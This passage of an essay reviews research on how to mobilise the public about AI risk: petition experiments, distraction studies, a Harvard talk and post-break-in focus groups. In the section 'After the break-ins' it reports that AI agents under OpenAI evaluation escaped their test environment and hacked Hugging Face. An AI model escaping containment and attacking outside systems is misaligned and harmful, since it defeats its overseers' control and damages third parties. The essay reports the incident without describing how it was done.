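The Lab also reports that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was. This is a correlation, because researchers can randomly assign what people read, but not how they feel about it. Someone who was already campaigning against a data centre might have been both angry and ready to sign before the study began.

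The ranking may also depend on the news. According to the forum post, anger about child safety rose sharply in people's written answers during the peak week of a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make fake nude images.

### From saying yes to signing

The best evidence on the gap between willingness and action comes from an experiment about jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about how AI and automation would affect work, randomly chosen to be optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, while a control group read no statement. Everyone could then say whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which had the same three outlooks.

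Almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said yes. The polling company didn't allow the link to Change.org until the end of the survey, so some people may have lost interest or closed the page. If the same ratio held in other studies of willingness, a message that made an extra 3% of people willing to sign would produce about two more signatures per thousand readers.

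The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points, but it had no measurable effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered that willingness by 3 points and the balanced statement by 3.5. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy opinions had disappeared. The researchers couldn't match real signatures to the statements people had read, so we don't know whether any statement changed what people did.

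This result is awkward for anyone who wants to campaign on jobs, but it has two possible explanations. About two-thirds of the control group already expected AI to reduce employment, so the pessimistic statement may have told people little they didn't already believe. The statement also ended with the politician promising to protect workers, which could have suggested that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

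The experiment also gives a reason not to overstate the role of anger. Of the people who signed a petition, 52% chose the balanced one and 36% the pessimistic one. In the later survey, people associated the balanced petition with anger and fear less than they did the other two. Anger may still help get people to a town meeting.

### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Lazar and other critics of the 2023 statement on extinction argued that AI's present harms were more urgent. A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that described AI as a possible catastrophe, a present problem or a benefit.

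University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People were much more concerned throughout about present harms, such as job losses and systematic bias in AI decisions. Similarly, with COVID-19 and the climate, worry about one didn't reduce worry about the other.

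Distraction could still happen where space or time is limited, as on a newspaper's front page or in a legislature that can debate only so many bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI systems as human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Because the experiments measured concern, they also can't show whether someone who has just read about extinction is less likely to sign a petition about biased hiring software.

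### An evening at Harvard

Extinction may need more explaining than job losses do, and a headline takes only a few seconds to read. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to an event at Harvard to hear Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed arguments and objections with a moderator for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares answers from before and after the event for the 89 people whose surveys could be matched.

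Participants twice estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimate, and the other eight kept theirs the same.

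The audience was not typical. They came to an evening discussion of a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already about one in two before Soares spoke. There was no comparison group, and Soares is one of the paper's two authors. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. The results suggest that an hour of argument can persuade interested newcomers, but not that it would persuade people who would never have attended.

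By the end, 96% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but nobody measured whether they did anything afterwards. Offering them a petition to sign as they left would have been a good way to test this.

### After the break-ins

All these tests predate July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only published test of messages since the attack seems to be Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The research firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how their reaction changes as they listen to a script.

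In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, Engagious argued that people should worry about a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By the second round, on 13 and 20 August, much more was publicly known about the Hugging Face attack, and Engagious told that story instead. Most participants hadn't heard it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that they no longer dismissed future catastrophes as scaremongering.

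That fits how Slovic's students rated accidents as warnings. But between the rounds, Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. The firm didn't assign people to scripts at random, and its summary gives no figures for how much opinions moved. Focus group participants also hear one another's reactions, so one horrified person can influence the rest.

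In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they were worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. This result may matter more to campaigners because, if it holds more widely, they don't have to convince people that extinction is likely before asking them to support stricter rules. They would still have to persuade those people to act on their support.

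### Disbelief, distance or nothing to do

People might ignore a message about extinction because they don't believe it, because it feels remote from their lives, or because they see nothing useful to do about it. Someone who doesn't believe the message needs better evidence, someone who finds the danger remote needs a reason to see it as her own problem, and someone who feels helpless needs an action with a realistic chance of working.

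Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to things they can't relate to themselves. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. The explanation about death, based on terror management theory, fits their results badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. Children were among the most successful themes, and focus groups discussing them repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots.

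The explanation about growth is more plausible. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two, and most people would guess much less. Someone who makes that mistake about AI may think superintelligence is a problem for her grandchildren. But the mistake could cause either disbelief or a sense of distance, so it doesn't show which of the two is the obstacle.

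Neither ranking of messages shows why some worked better than others. Losing a job to AI is easier to believe than extinction, closer to most people's lives and easier to imagine a law preventing, so the message about jobs could have done better for any of those reasons. In the British trial, people who read about extinction presumably had the same petition to sign as everyone else, so they had something to do. But they may have doubted that a petition could stop superintelligence, while readers of the environmental argument may have thought it could limit how much water a data centre uses. The Hugging Face story probably made a catastrophe seem both more believable and less remote.

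One reader of the forum post commented that they would not join a movement devoted only to extinction risk, because they thought the extinction arguments were wrong, but would join one about harms that are already visible. A more personal story or an easier petition would not move someone like that to act. One comment can't show how common this attitude is, though.

A message about a danger that people find believable and familiar can still fail to mobilise them. Unemployment is a familiar danger, and most participants in the jobs experiment already believed that AI would destroy jobs. The researchers offered them a petition, but the pessimistic statement didn't make them more willing to sign it. In the climate trials, telling people that marching works was likewise not enough to make them want to march.

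Researchers could run a better trial by giving everyone the same warning about extinction and randomizing separately whether each person also sees each of three additions: the Hugging Face story, a passage about the reader's own family, and an account of a particular law that signatures could help to pass. They could then count how many people sign a real petition after reading one of the eight resulting messages. If about a quarter of people signed without a given addition, roughly 2,500 participants, fewer than in Social Change Lab's trial, would give the researchers a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point increase from it.

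### Who runs the tests

The organisations that put extinction last want to mobilise the public and have a stake in how others do it. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* explains that the Centre wrote the American paper with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State. The paper argues from the start that somebody needs to mobilise the public about AI.

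Social Change Lab's proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund as one of the Lab's recent funders. The fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. In its article on the trial, the Lab reports that the environment was the most motivating topic and urges other funders to support the same kind of work.

None of this makes the results wrong. The Lab registered its trial in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient findings. Trippenbach and colleagues say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they were reporting bad news about their own cause. A subtler problem is that the people who run a test usually write the messages too, and may write better ones for themes they know how to sell. The climate megastudy reduced this risk by using messages from outside researchers.

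*Messages, frames and messengers* proposes a neutral body for AI like Climate Outreach, a British organisation that turns research on audiences into free advice for anyone who talks to the public about the climate. Such a body would help, because the academics who have run large experiments on AI messages haven't compared extinction with other harms as a reason to act, and the groups that have made the comparison are close to campaigns.

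### Whether to lead with extinction

Some groups still emphasize extinction in their messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley, California, where content creators who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned how to tell people that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

Trippenbach and colleagues would rather start with harms people already recognise and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also cover catastrophes. For example, a law prompted by chatbot suicides could require companies to test AI systems before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for damage. The forum post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The act followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, whose death a coroner attributed partly to harmful online content. It regulates far more than the kind of material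 she saw.

But a campaign about a narrow harm may win only a narrow remedy. The American paper itself warns that legislators could stop at age limits for chatbots. Campaigns against data centres show how this can happen. In Uruguay, campaigners objected to how much drinking water a Google data centre would use, and the project went ahead after Google made it smaller and dropped water cooling. In the Netherlands, residents of Zeewolde helped to defeat a huge data centre planned by Meta, and the country later restricted the largest ones to two sites. The campaigners got much of what they wanted, but neither result requires anyone to check whether an AI system is safe. Refusing data centres might slow AI development if enough places did it, though companies can often build elsewhere.

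Message tests may also undervalue messages about extinction because they measure the average person's response. Suppose one person in a thousand would give up every weekend to prevent extinction, while most people would sign one petition about electricity bills and do nothing more. The message about bills would score higher in any message test, but a campaign about extinction might still produce a stronger organisation. The right message also depends on the audience. According to the forum post, which argues against leading with extinction in public, ControlAI's team of three used the case about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

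The post also cites a fall in concern about loss of control, reported by Seismic, as a sign that warnings about extinction are failing. The missing question wording is one reason to doubt that fall. Another is that two Seismic employees, Trippenbach and a co-author, report in their paper that this concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls.

Campaigners can warn about extinction alongside other harms from AI. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, moving on to the Hugging Face attack and then to future catastrophes, and finishing with policies that would help. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. That might help people who think nothing can be done. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction needn't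 make people care less about present harms, so campaigners may lose little by including it. But someone who finds the claim absurd could stop listening, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't test that. Engagious didn't try a script that opened with extinction, so we can't tell from its work either.
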